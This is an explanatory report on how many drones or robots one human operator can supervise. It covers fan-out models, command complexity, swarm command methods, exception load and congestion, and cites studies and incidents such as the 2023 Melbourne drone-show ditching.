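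*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, provides some evidence that spare time is useful. The study compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs who shared the same robots. With 14 robots searching for bombs and mines, each member of a pair handled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. Pair members also reported 27% less time pressure and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. The pairs did not find many more bombs and mines, partly because the experiment gave them too little left to do. A separate computer simulation suggested that operators may achieve more below their maximum load. On this evidence, 70% is a sensible planning margin for drones that cannot wait long, and a cautious one for drones that can.

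### When several drones need help at once

Average utilisation is a poor guide to how many vehicles an operator can manage when several may need attention at once. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagine three cars that drive themselves except in traffic circles, where one remote operator has to steer. If the cars keep a steady speed, a planner can space them so that no two ever enter a circle together. If surrounding traffic can change their speeds, two cars may need steering at once, so the operator can safely manage only one car, however little attention each needs on average. If the cars can pull over and wait, the operator can manage all three by steering them in turn.

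Drones also differ in how long they can wait for help. One with rotors can hover until the operator is free, as long as its battery lasts, but one in the last seconds of an attack run cannot. Helping a drone may also take a long time. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. During that time, the operator would have to leave all the other vehicles alone or try to watch them while helping.

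### What the operator believes about the drone

In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, neglect time was more than twice as long in teams of eight robots as in teams of two, although the robots were identical. Robots in the larger teams went deeper into the maze, so their journeys were longer. People with only two robots also repeatedly interrupted them to change their goals and routes. Neglect time reflects the operator's habits as well as the robot's ability.

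Perkins and colleagues built their 2025 model on this distinction. They replace neglect time with two quantities: how long a robot can work without help, and how long the operator thinks it can. The first sets an upper bound on how many robots one operator can manage, called the potential fan-out. The number operators actually manage, the actual fan-out, falls further below that bound as the difference between the two times grows.

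The basic formula shows that an operator loses working drones by trusting them either too little or too much. The drone in the example can work alone for 300 seconds. A nervous operator who trusts it for only 120 seconds will keep returning early and can manage 5 drones instead of 11. An overconfident operator who leaves it for 500 seconds could visit 17 drones in rotation, but each would stand idle for the last 200 seconds, so fewer than ten would be working at any moment. More confidence cannot raise the number of working drones above what their own ability allows.

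The study that Perkins and colleagues presented at ICRA, a robotics conference, found the two older models too optimistic and the new one more accurate. Their follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), presented at the RO-MAN conference, used a different test setting and varied the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and how people interacted with them. The new model was again more accurate. After a correction for measurement error, its predictions stayed within a fixed bound, while those of the older models had no upper limit.

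Crandall and Cummings found the opposite error, with the basic formula predicting too few robots for their maze. The difference may come from how each study measured neglect time. Crandall and Cummings counted it as ending whenever the operator chose to step in, so every needless interruption made the robots look less capable than they were. A designer who instead uses the longest time a robot can work alone will tend to overestimate the number, because operators step in sooner than that.

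*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a dissertation covering three experiments, concludes that fan-out depends on the match between a robot's ability and the operator's attention, not on autonomy alone. An armed force may gain nothing from drones that can fly unaided for twice as long if its operators still check them every two minutes. Perkins also extends the model to operators who command robots in groups. Grouping was necessary to reach high numbers, but it made individual robots harder to observe and direct. So far the evidence for the model comes from the people who developed it, and an independent test would carry more weight.

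### Measured ceilings

*Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. People achieved the most with eight robots. Their workload rose with each increase in team size, and the performance of each robot fell. The researchers considered this consistent with earlier work suggesting a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. Because the study tested only three team sizes, the true peak could lie anywhere between four and twelve robots.

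Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, split the job to see which part limited operators. One group steered the robots and searched for victims with their cameras. A second group only steered, to explore as wide an area as possible, and a third only operated the cameras while the robots followed fixed paths. The group that did the whole job again improved from four robots to eight and got worse with twelve. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, identify navigation as the limiting task and recommend automating it while people continue to recognise targets. The limit of 8 to 12 therefore applies to operators who plan the robots' paths themselves, and it should not apply unchanged to drones that navigate themselves.

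Reported figures are higher for more autonomous vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell report that operators in earlier simulations managed 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Whetten and colleagues cite other work by Cummings for a range of 12 to 16 vehicles per operator, and say that reaching it depends mainly on how much the vehicles control themselves, navigate and handle their payload without help. At the low end of the range they describe, a single robot needs two or three people.

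An operator can also have many more robots than they actively control. In the simpler version of Whetten and colleagues' experiment, people working alone had six robots for finding bombs, but in checks every 30 seconds, they were actively controlling only 3.47 on average. Counting all six would overstate the number under active control by more than two-thirds.

### No universal number

These ceilings differ partly because the jobs differ. Cummings and Mitchell found that raising the number of plan changes from 7 to 13 significantly increased both queue wait and awareness wait, even with the same people, software and number of drones. They warn against applying their figures to other settings. The ceiling for a quiet patrol would differ from that for a contested strike, even with identical drones.

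There are also few studies to compare. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, in *How many Robots is too many?*, searched for research since 2000 on one person controlling several robots, and only 35 of the 658 records they found met their criteria. Humann and Pollard (2019), in *Human Factors in the Scalability of Multirobot Operation*, supplemented their review with a simulation. Most of the experiments above tested 12 to 48 people, many of them students, with simulated robots. Crandall and Cummings note that their simulated robots always had exact information about their positions, which real robots typically lack.

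Even in a perfect experiment, the best team size would depend on how success is scored. Crandall and Cummings deducted one point for each lost robot and found that teams of four to six robots scored best. They point out that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. Without a penalty for lost robots, people would have done at least as well with six or eight robots as with four, while a ten-point penalty would have made smaller teams look much better. By the same reasoning, an army can give each operator more drones if they are cheap, expendable attack drones than if they have to come home.

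## What changes when a swarm is commanded as one unit?

The ceilings of 8 to 12 robots come from experiments in which the operator dealt with each robot in turn. An operator who marks an area on a map and orders a swarm to search it makes one decision, whether the swarm has 20 drones or 200. If the drones divide up the area, plan their routes and keep apart by themselves, adding more of them doesn't add to the operator's work. On this argument, the ceiling limits only how many drones an operator has time to control one by one, so it doesn't apply to a swarm commanded as one unit.

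### Command complexity

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how fast its running time grows with the size of the problem. Michael Lewis, one of the researchers behind the alarm experiments, and his colleagues applied the same idea to operators. Command complexity is how the number of operator actions grows with the number of robots. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, distinguish three cases and borrow the notation for algorithms, where n is the number of robots:

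- constant, or O(1): one action commands any number of robots, as when the operator draws a search region
- proportional, or O(n): the robots work independently and each needs the same set of actions, so twice as many robots take twice the effort
- faster than proportional, or O(>n): the robots depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them by hand.

When an operator coordinates robots by hand, moving one can create the need to move another. If two robots are pushing a box and one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. How steeply this work grows with the number of robots depends on the task. If an operator had to check every drone's timing against every other drone's, 5 drones would require 10 checks and 50 would require 1,225.

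Fan-out describes the case where effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, so Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) treat it as a special case of command complexity in their survey, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*. On their graph of effort against number of robots, the proportional line eventually crosses the limit of what a person can do, and the curve for hand-coordinated robots crosses it much sooner. The line for constant effort never reaches the limit. Sycara and Lewis call these relationships hypothesised, and the graph is not based on measurements.

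The same drones can fall under all three cases in one mission, because complexity depends on the task. In Sycara and Lewis's example, several unmanned aircraft appear on one map display. Drawing a search area takes the same effort for any number of aircraft. Setting waypoints for each aircraft takes effort in proportion to their number, and timing the waypoints so that the aircraft attack together takes effort that grows faster than their number. Approving targets takes effort in proportion to the number of targets, since each needs its own decision.

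Commanding a swarm as one unit can take a lot of effort, even if that effort doesn't grow with the number of drones. Suppose it takes 120 seconds to plan a search for a whole swarm and 30 seconds to instruct one drone. The collective order then saves time only if the swarm has at least five drones. Command complexity also counts actions, and Olsen and Wood found that expressing a command took up only a minor part of each interaction. An operator may need longer to decide whether to send 200 drones into a town than whether to send 20, even though both orders take one click.

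### Five ways to give the command

Researchers have tried several forms of collective command, which leave different amounts to the drones.

| Method | What the operator specifies | What the drones or their software decide |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a group | Which drones, and which behaviour they should follow | How each drone moves within that behaviour |
| Placing a beacon | A location, a range and a behaviour | How each drone that comes within range carries it out |
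| Steering a leader | The path of one drone or a few | How the others follow, by reacting to their neighbours |
| Switching the shared behaviour | One behaviour for the whole swarm, such as spreading out | Positions, spacing and routes |
| Calling a tactic | A goal and a place, such as a building to survey | Which drones go, how they split the job and how they get there |

An operator can command part of a swarm by selecting a group of drones or by placing a beacon. To select a group, the operator drags a rectangle around some drones on the screen, much as in a strategy video game, and gives them an order. A beacon stays where the operator puts it and keeps influencing any drone that passes. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared the two methods in *Human-Swarm Interaction* on a swarm that foraged for information, and Sycara and Lewis report results from 32 novices in five environments.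 In open terrain, a simple automatic rule did better than the people. As the experimenters added obstacles, walls and hallways, human help became more valuable, and people who selected groups did better than the rule. The novices did worse with beacons than with selection. In principle, though, beacons suit large swarms, because the operator does not have to decide which drones to pick.

When the operator steers one drone as a leader, the others react to it. In one version they recognise the leader and copy its heading, while in another they treat it like any other neighbour, so it only shifts the average direction they follow. The survey by Kolling and colleagues reports that recognisable leaders gave operators better control, but that the second version coped better with large sensor errors. One leader-based system also worked reasonably well as the swarm grew, in a task without obstacles.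 However, steering continuously takes more training and attention than giving occasional orders, and it usually needs a fast link.

An operator can switch the swarm's shared behaviour with a single choice from a library: gather, spread out, or flock in one direction. Each drone follows simple rules about its neighbours, without a plan for the whole swarm, so the operator has to predict what pattern will emerge. In one experiment in the survey, people chose whether a swarm scattered among obstacles should spread out or gather to cover as much ground as possible. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and 80% after 50 trials. Operators can also adjust a behaviour's settings, such as the distance between drones, but designers usually fix these before the mission.

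An operator delegates the most by commanding a tactic. Taranta and colleagues split the work into three layers. Tactics organise the group, "primitives" are instructions for individual drones, and algorithms turn those instructions into sensing and movement. Tactics can also contain other tactics. A "breach" might combine watching, entering, exploring and securing a building, so one command can start a long sequence of tasks.

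The software also has scaling problems. Sycara and Lewis warn that systems which assign roles to robots need so much communication that they become too slow for very large teams. Swarms that rely on simple local rules avoid this bottleneck, but their designers have to settle most of their behaviour in advance, so they are hard to redirect during a mission. Taranta and colleagues later ran 174 vehicles with tactics, so the bottleneck does not rule out swarms of that size. Still, an order takes the same effort regardless of swarm size only if the designers have foreseen it. An operator who wants something that is not in the library has to build it from smaller commands, possibly drone by drone.

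### Counting groups instead of drones

Fan-out applies to groups if the operator can treat each group as a single robot. Interaction time is then the time the operator spends on a group, and neglect time is how long the group can work alone. With m drones in each group:

drones per operator = m × fan-out = m × (NT/IT + 1)

In the running example, with 30-second visits and a 300-second neglect time, the fan-out of 11 now limits the number of groups rather than the number of drones. One operator can command 110 drones in groups of 10, or 330 in groups of 30, with the same workload. The formula doesn't limit the size of a group.

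Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (2016), tested this way of counting with simulated flocks of 100 agents. They added observation time (OT), the time the operator needs to work out what a flock is doing before correcting it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + OT) + 1

Thirty-three people each had four flocks to keep on course, and could see only one flock at a time. Both the desired headings and the flocks drifted. To turn a flock, the person moved a point on the screen that attracted some of its agents, and the rest followed their neighbours. To make the job harder, the experimenters made the headings drift faster in some sessions, which shortened neglect time. In some sessions, they let people influence only 40 agents instead of 70 and see only 2 instead of 20, which lengthened each visit. A flock counted towards fan-out if it stayed within 5 degrees of the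 right heading for at least half the session.

| Time per visit (IT + OT) | Neglect time | Predicted fan-out | Actual fan-out | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | 19 seconds | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| 5.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| 18.5 seconds | 19 seconds | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| 18.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

In the easiest sessions, people kept almost three flocks on course, or about 290 agents, far more than one person can control separately. In the hardest sessions, they averaged half a flock. Both had 400 agents, so the number of agents was a poor guide to difficulty, which depended on how much time each flock needed and how quickly it went wrong.

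The formula predicted the broad pattern, but its predictions were too high in all four conditions, even after Brown and colleagues had rounded them down. The task also made collective command easier, because a flock only had to fly in a given direction and tended to hold together when left alone. A group that has to search a building can fail in more ways. The study shows that one person can manage several large groups, but because every flock had 100 agents, it can't show whether a group of 100 needs more attention than a group of 10.

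### When the multiplication works

Multiplying fan-out by group size gives the number of drones one operator can command only if a larger group needs no more attention than a smaller one. Suppose each visit takes 20 seconds plus one second per drone, perhaps because the operator glances at every drone's status. Each group can still work alone for 300 seconds.

| Drones per group | Time per visit | Groups per operator | Drones per operator | If visits stayed at 30 seconds |
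|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds | 11 | 110 | 110 |
| 30 | 50 seconds | 7 | 210 | 330 |
| 100 | 120 seconds | 3.5 | 350 | 1,100 |

One second per drone removes more than two-thirds of the gain that groups of 100 seemed to offer. A shorter neglect time has a larger effect. If a group of 30 needs attention three times as often as a group of 10, it can work alone for only 100 seconds. Even if each visit takes only 30 seconds, the operator can then manage just over four groups, or 130 drones, which is only 20 more than with groups of 10. Groups could well need more frequent attention as they grow if each extra drone adds exceptions, the problems that software passes to the operator.

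The flock experiment suggests that visits may become longer when the operator can influence fewer of the agents. In preliminary trials, eight people turned flocks of 100 at an average of 4.9 degrees per second when they could influence 70 agents, and 3.0 degrees per second when they could influence 40. Brown and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between span, the number of agents the person influences, and persistence, how long the influence has to last. If the operator can influence only 40 drones while the flock grows from 100 to 400, turning it may take much longer or become impossible.

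Shaping a group can be harder than steering it. In related work on surrounding an oil spill, the operator placed special agents called mediators to bend a ring of circling robots into the right outline. Even simple polygons needed so many mediators that placing them could become as hard as controlling the swarm. The researchers reduced the number by making each robot follow only its nearest neighbour in front, which stopped the robots from pulling one another back into a circle. Rules that the operator never sees can therefore affect whether a command stays simple as the group grows.

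The mission must also not require more groups as the swarm grows. If the swarm grows from 110 drones to 330 and all the new drones join existing groups, the operator still has 11 groups. But if the commander wants to survey three times as many buildings at once with ten drones on each, there are 33 groups, three times as many as the operator can manage. Even if nobody planned to add groups, the new drones may have to form them, because 30 drones may survey a building hardly faster than 10. Collective command helps most when extra drones can do more of the same job in the same place.

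In their survey, Kolling and colleagues expect command complexity to stay constant as a swarm grows, provided the operator treats it as a single entity. Once the operator splits the swarm or gives sub-swarms separate orders, they expect complexity to fall between constant and proportional to the swarm's size, or potentially to grow faster than that. The faster growth could arise when groups depend on one another. If one group has to watch a street while a second enters a building and a third relays their signals, a delay in one changes what the others should do. The operator then has to coordinate the groups as they would individual robots pushing a box together.

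### A model built for groups

Perkins objects that the older fan-out models assume each interaction serves only one robot. Brown and colleagues kept the old formula but substituted a flock for the single robot. Perkins's dissertation instead extends the newer model, which accounts for the operator's trust in the robots as well as their ability. Perkins reports that the extended model accurately captured performance when people commanded robots either singly or in groups, which the older models could not do.

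Trusting the drones too little reduces the number an operator can command by more when they are in groups, because each unnecessary visit takes time that could have gone to another whole group instead of a single drone. The nervous operator who returns after 120 seconds manages 5 groups instead of 11, so with groups of 30 the total falls from 330 drones to 150. But returning early may be reasonable when the operator can see less of what each drone in a group is doing.

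Some evidence suggests that there need not be a ceiling. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, a 2014 online study with large swarms of simple robots, reports that some swarm tasks do not show the plateau it cites from Olsen and Wood's work, where fan-out levelled off at about eight robots. The group formula also allows for this, provided both conditions hold.

### Commands that do not mention the number of drones

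A scale-invariant command stays the same whatever the size of the swarm. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the operator describes where the swarm should spend its time by drawing areas to explore and areas to avoid, and each robot plans its own path.

The method is called ergodic control. It treats the drawing as a map of how much attention each place deserves. If one district deserves twice as much as another, the drones together should spend twice as much time there. The software first breaks the map into a set of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and records how strongly each pattern contributes. It can describe the swarm's movements in the same way:

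strength of pattern k = average value of pattern k at the drones' positions, over all drones and all moments

The drones then move so that the strengths for their own paths get closer to those for the map. Because each strength is an average, the list is the same length for 10 drones as for 50. More drones cover the map faster, but neither the drawing nor the list has to change. If a drone drops out, the others can keep working towards the same map without a new order.

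In simulation, the researchers sent the same drawing to 10, 25 and 50 agents. They also field-tested the system in the DARPA programme, with four rovers and later two. This clearly demonstrates constant command complexity, since the operator's input was identical. But *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* reports no measurements of operator workload, so it does not show whether the operator's job after giving the order also stayed the same as the swarm grew. A map of areas is also well suited to searching and patrolling, but much less suited to a mission in which one group has to finish before another starts.

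### Herding through a robot helper

Some swarms accept no commands. To move a flock of birds away from an airport, for example, a person has to influence it from outside, as a shepherd does with a dog. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested two ways of controlling a robot helper that herds a swarm. In a virtual-reality game, 24 people had 90 seconds to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen using one helper. The agents stayed near their neighbours and moved away from the helper when it approached.

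In one version, people steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons to make it circle the flock to the left or right, drive the flock forward, or stop, and software worked out the movements. The software drew the tightest boundary around the flock and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest point. To drive the flock, it placed the helper just beyond that distance, on the side away from the pen, and kept correcting its position as the flock moved.

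People penned an average of about 20 agents with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale. In both versions the person influenced the whole flock through one helper, so the study does not compare collective command with separate control. The gain came from letting software plan the helper's path, which supports the idea behind tactics that an operator does better by choosing a manoeuvre than by carrying it out. Still, ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two.

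Yadav and colleagues used only flocks of 25 agents, so they could not test whether the advantage lasts as a swarm grows. The operator would have the same four buttons for a flock of 250, but the flock might split. Loosely bound flocks already split at 25, and the software had to ignore fragments of one or two agents so they would not distort its estimate of the flock's centre. One participant wanted several helpers to round up the fragments, but the operator would then have had several robots to direct again.

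## Which work still grows with the number of drones?

An order to a whole swarm takes the same effort for 20 drones as for 200. But the larger swarm will have more drones that lose contact, block one another or fail to take off. When the software can't solve such a problem, it passes the drone to the operator as an exception, and the operator has to deal with it individually. If this work grows with the swarm, it still limits how many drones one operator can handle, even with collective command.

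### The exception load

Suppose a swarm has n drones, each drone produces r exceptions per hour, and each exception takes the operator s seconds. Handling them all takes n × r × s of the 3,600 seconds in an hour:

utilisation = n × r × s / 3600

The table assumes one exception per drone per hour and 30 seconds for each. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and so are the calculations below that use them.

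| Drones | Exceptions per hour | Share of one operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8% |
| 84 | 84 | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 83% |
| 120 | 120 | 100% |
| 300 | 300 | 250% (two and a half people) |

An operator who keeps 30% of each hour free, the usual planning margin against queues, can look after 84 drones. With 300 drones and the same margin, each drone can have only 8.4 seconds of attention per hour. Software could meet that limit by making exceptions rarer, quicker to handle or both. One 30-second exception per drone every three and a half hours would come close to the limit.

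This is the earlier fan-out formula without the routine visits. The drone in the running example needed 30 seconds of attention every 330 seconds, which gave a fan-out of 11. Under collective command, it needs 30 seconds every 3,600, which gives 120. On these numbers, collective command raises the ceiling about elevenfold but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the attention each drone needs (r × s) would have to halve every time the number of drones doubles.

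### Crowding

The formula treats r as fixed, but r can rise with the size of the swarm because drones get in one another's way. A swarm of n drones has n × (n − 1) / 2 possible pairs, so 10 drones form 45 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950. Suppose each pair causes one exception every 100 hours, on top of the hourly exception from each drone. With 10 drones, the pairs add about one exception every two hours. With 100, they add almost 50 an hour, and handling all the exceptions would take 125% of the operator's time instead of 83%. The ceiling at 70% utilisation drops from 84 drones to 63.

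That calculation is pessimistic, because many pairs of drones never come near each other. If the search area grows with the swarm, each drone keeps about the same number of neighbours and r need not rise. It rises when more drones share the same space, as they usually do where they take off and land.

DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small in its field exercises. Before the Fort Campbell exercise, Brown and Adams calculated that the area had room for 206 vehicles if each kept its safety distance, fewer than the 240 planned (*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, 2023). They also simulated 60 drones leaving to survey 12 buildings, in 1,600 runs across two training sites. They varied the spacing between drones from 2 to 5 metres and launched them either all at once or in up to six waves, 90 seconds apart.

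Most blockages happened in or near the launch area. Wider spacing reduced the total time drones spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves usually helped too, but the best number of waves depended on the mission. Going beyond three made congestion worse for one set of buildings but made little difference for another set in the same town. A planner would therefore have to test each new mission in advance, which reduces the operator's work during the flight but adds work beforehand.

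In the simulations, drones had fewer blockages when congestion was at its worst, because stuck drones never got far enough to meet another obstacle, but each blockage lasted longer. An operator could therefore see alerts fall while the swarm was coming to a standstill. Brown and Adams cite earlier work by Lerman and Galstyan that found a similar limit on output. Adding robots raised the swarm's total performance at first, although each robot did less, and eventually lowered the total.

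### When many drones need help at once

An hourly average doesn't show when the work arrives. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones loses its radio link once every ten hours, and every drone then needs 30 seconds of help. This adds only 0.1 to r and raises utilisation from 83% to 92%. But the last drone in the queue waits almost 50 minutes, and the small aircraft at Fort Campbell could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.

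Something similar happened at a drone show over Melbourne's harbour on 14 July 2023. The 500 drones flew preprogrammed routes, so they were not a swarm in the strict sense, but one pilot supervised them all with help from a copilot. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the wind was stronger than the drones could handle. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 reported errors. Another 78 reported being out of position over the next half minute, and about two minutes after launch the total was over 400.

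The pilot ordered the whole fleet to hold position. The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any drones, but the second command went through. The pilot then tried to bring back the drones with the worst errors one by one. The software could also recall the whole fleet at once, but the drones had no sensors for avoiding one another and would probably have collided. Their motors weren't strong enough to hold them in place, and 427 drones in all ended up in the water.

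The software sorted errors by urgency, which should help an operator with too many to read. Red meant the pilot had to act immediately, orange meant the drone would return by itself, and blue meant the pilot only needed to watch. Being out of position was a blue error, which is reasonable for one drone. But at the peak, 397 drones reported it at once, a clear sign of a common cause.

A small display on the same screen showed the cause, a wind speed that passed the drones' limit within 20 seconds of the launch command. Neither pilot knew the display existed, and the software gave no alert. Both told investigators they would have ended the show if they had noticed the wind speed. A single wind warning could have replaced hundreds of errors about drones. But too many exceptions were not the only problem. The ATSB also blames decisions made before take-off, including the pilot's decision to launch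 when the wind on the ground was already close to the limit.

Driverless taxis had the same problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The backlog delayed some responses, which added to the traffic jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

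Some of the stuck taxis were also blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might have had to free particular cars first, or several together, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. In terms of command complexity, the work then grows faster than the number of vehicles.

### More groups, more types and single drones

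Dividing a swarm into groups adds to the load. In the running example, each group takes about 9% of the operator's time, however many drones it contains. The exceptions come on top of that. If the operator is to stay within 70% utilisation, every extra group leaves less time for exceptions and so reduces the total number of drones:

| Groups | Time left for exceptions | Drones in total |
|---|---|---|
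| 1 | 61% | 73 |
| 2 | 52% | 62 |
| 4 | 34% | 40 |
| 7 | 6% | 7 |

With seven groups, the operator has time for only one drone in each. Commanding 330 drones in 11 groups of 30 would take almost four people, although treating each group as a single robot suggested that one would be enough. The 11 groups would take up all of one operator's time, and the exceptions would keep almost three more people busy.

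The operator's workload can also change during a mission. Hunt and colleagues note that it can jump when robots fail, move to other jobs or join partway through. An operator who starts with two groups may have four by the time the swarm finds something worth investigating.

Mixed fleets create work because one drone can't always replace another. CCAST's building survey, for example, needs four drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. If the drone with the downward-facing camera fails and there is no spare, the roof goes unsurveyed even if dozens of drones with forward-facing cameras are idle. With more types of drone, the mission needs more kinds of spares, and the operator has more reason to check which drones the software has chosen.

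Sometimes the operator has to choose the drones personally. Some of the swarms at Fort Campbell combined real and simulated vehicles, and the software assigned both kinds to the same tasks. Once, a commander who had to launch only the simulated ones had to pick them out by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander told Adams and colleagues about feeling "red lined" when constantly having to specify tactics and unable to trust the automatic assignment. If picking one drone takes three seconds, picking 20 takes a minute, so the effort of giving the order again grows with the number of drones.

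### Software that resolves or bundles exceptions

The counterargument is that better software can reduce both r and s. If it does so quickly enough, swarms can grow without overloading their operators.

The most direct way to lower r is to let drones solve their own problems. When a CCAST drone couldn't find a clear route, it hovered and restarted its search every 10 seconds. After 30 seconds, it reset the whole planning process. It kept trying until it found a route or its battery ran low and it flew home. If a blockage lasted, the commander could "nudge" the drone to a slightly different height, or cancel its task and give it another.

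Most blockages were short. In the first hour of one shift with 74 vehicles, Brown and Adams counted 241 that lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds. If each of the 241 had taken 30 seconds of the commander's time, the commander would have had about two hours of work to do in that hour. Waymo chose the same remedy after the power cut. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company planned to improve how its cars handle outages.

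But the remaining exceptions are likely to be the difficult ones, so s may rise as r falls. Suppose software resolves nine out of ten exceptions in a swarm of 300 drones, and the rest take two minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The operator's load falls from 250% to 100%, rather than to the 25% it would reach if each exception still took 30 seconds. Automatic retries can also hide a failure. A drone that hovers while it searches for a route uses up its battery and may return home without doing any of its work.

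Bundling reduces the time per drone by combining exceptions that have the same cause. If 30 drones lose contact behind the same building and the operator handles them through one message in a minute, each drone takes two seconds, well below the 8.4 seconds available in a swarm of 300. Bundling is especially useful when many drones fail at once, because handling them individually would take too long.

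The software has to identify the common cause, however. If it groups drones by symptom alone, it may combine 25 that are struggling in the wind with five that have damaged motors, and the operator will send all 30 the same instruction. One mistake can then lose 30 drones instead of one. The operator also needs a suitable command to send. In Melbourne, the pilot could hold or recall the whole fleet with one command, but neither was a good response to the wind.

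### Replacing failed drones

Software can also handle a drone's failure by giving its job to another drone. *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm*, a 2025 design for drones that collect data from electricity meters, does this for the leader, the drone that coordinates the rest. The operator names a backup before the mission, and the backup takes over immediately if the leader crashes or loses contact. The leader also monitors its own battery and temperature so it can predict some failures and hand over in advance.

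Two designs extend the idea to the rest of the swarm. In *LAEI* (2026), a mothership collects reports from the drones and redistributes their goals when a drone fails. If its guidance stops arriving, the drones continue with their last valid assignments. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), each drone monitors its own condition. A drone with a weak motor reports the fault, and the software gives it a less critical job, such as relaying radio messages from high up. If a drone's regular signal stops, the software removes it from the roster.

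Replacement spares the operator from handling many exceptions, but it can introduce errors. A drone that has gone silent may be working normally behind a building, as CCAST's vehicles often were. If the software replaces it, two drones may end up doing the same job, and the first may still be following an old assignment. Replacements also add traffic. CCAST kept the old drone in place until the new one arrived if the task needed constant coverage, and otherwise the old drone left straight away. In both cases, one drone flew out and another flew back, which Brown and Adams warn can increase congestion.

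The health-monitoring design is also meant to prevent the collisions that made a full recall risky in Melbourne. Each drone returns at its own altitude, assigned in advance by its identification number. This is simple and requires no decision from the operator, but it may not scale. With 2 metres between altitudes, 100 drones would need almost 200 metres of airspace, but the Melbourne show's permit set a limit of 120 metres. Drones could share an altitude if they stayed apart horizontally, though the software would then have to coordinate their routes.

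There are more designs for swarms that absorb losses than there is field evidence that they work. In the field test of *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, hardware problems cut the team from four rovers to two, and the remaining pair still adapted to the areas that the operator drew. The principle therefore worked on real machines, but on a very small scale. To find r for a large swarm, researchers would have to count how often its software still calls for a person.

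### Treating drones as expendable

An operator can save even more time by ignoring lost drones. If a drone is cheap, lands harmlessly and has others to cover its work, s is close to zero. In a swarm of 300, losing 30 drones would reduce performance somewhat but require almost no attention from the operator.

This works only if the faulty drone leaves the swarm, because drones that copy their neighbours can spread one member's error to the rest. A drone with a damaged motor, for example, can pull the whole group off course. *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) concludes that a swarm is far more vulnerable to the continuing influence of faulty robots than to the loss of individual members.

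Finding a faulty drone in a swarm can be hard. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), people watched a simulated swarm in which one drone had failed. In one task, 51% correctly identified the local cluster containing the faulty drone, but only 11% identified the drone itself. Yet they rated the task as fairly easy, at 3.75 on a scale where 4 meant "easy". The researchers' remedy was software that limits a suspect drone's influence on its neighbours, so that the swarm stays on course without the operator having to find the fault. The software can also mistakenly ignore a healthy drone that has turned to avoid an obstacle the others haven't detected.

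Drones also can't be treated as expendable when a falling one could hurt someone. In Melbourne, the software shut off the motors of any drone that stayed outside the permitted area. This was acceptable because the organisers had closed part of the harbour and used boats to keep people away. The operator's manual also required one ground crew member for every 100 drones. Over a crowded street, every failing drone would need a safe place to land, and someone might have to choose it.

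An operator also can't write off an armed drone that loses contact. Somebody has to find out where it is, whether its warhead is live and who is nearby. Suppose 30 drones in a swarm of 300 carry explosives, and each causes one exception an hour that takes five minutes to handle. Those 30 would occupy two and a half people, as many as all 300 drones did at 30 seconds each. If a pilot also has to steer each drone by hand at the end of its attack, that work grows with the number of attacks.

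### What current designs have tested

Some new systems focus on making orders easier to give. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026), the operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". Software turns it into a mission for several drones and reports the location of any incident, with pictures. The researchers tested the system with one to five drones and derived a rule for how long a mission takes, which helps the operator decide how many to send. But if each drone raised one exception an hour and each exception took 30 seconds to handle, five drones would take up only 4% of the operator's time, so a trial of that size could easily miss a problem that would overwhelm someone with 100.

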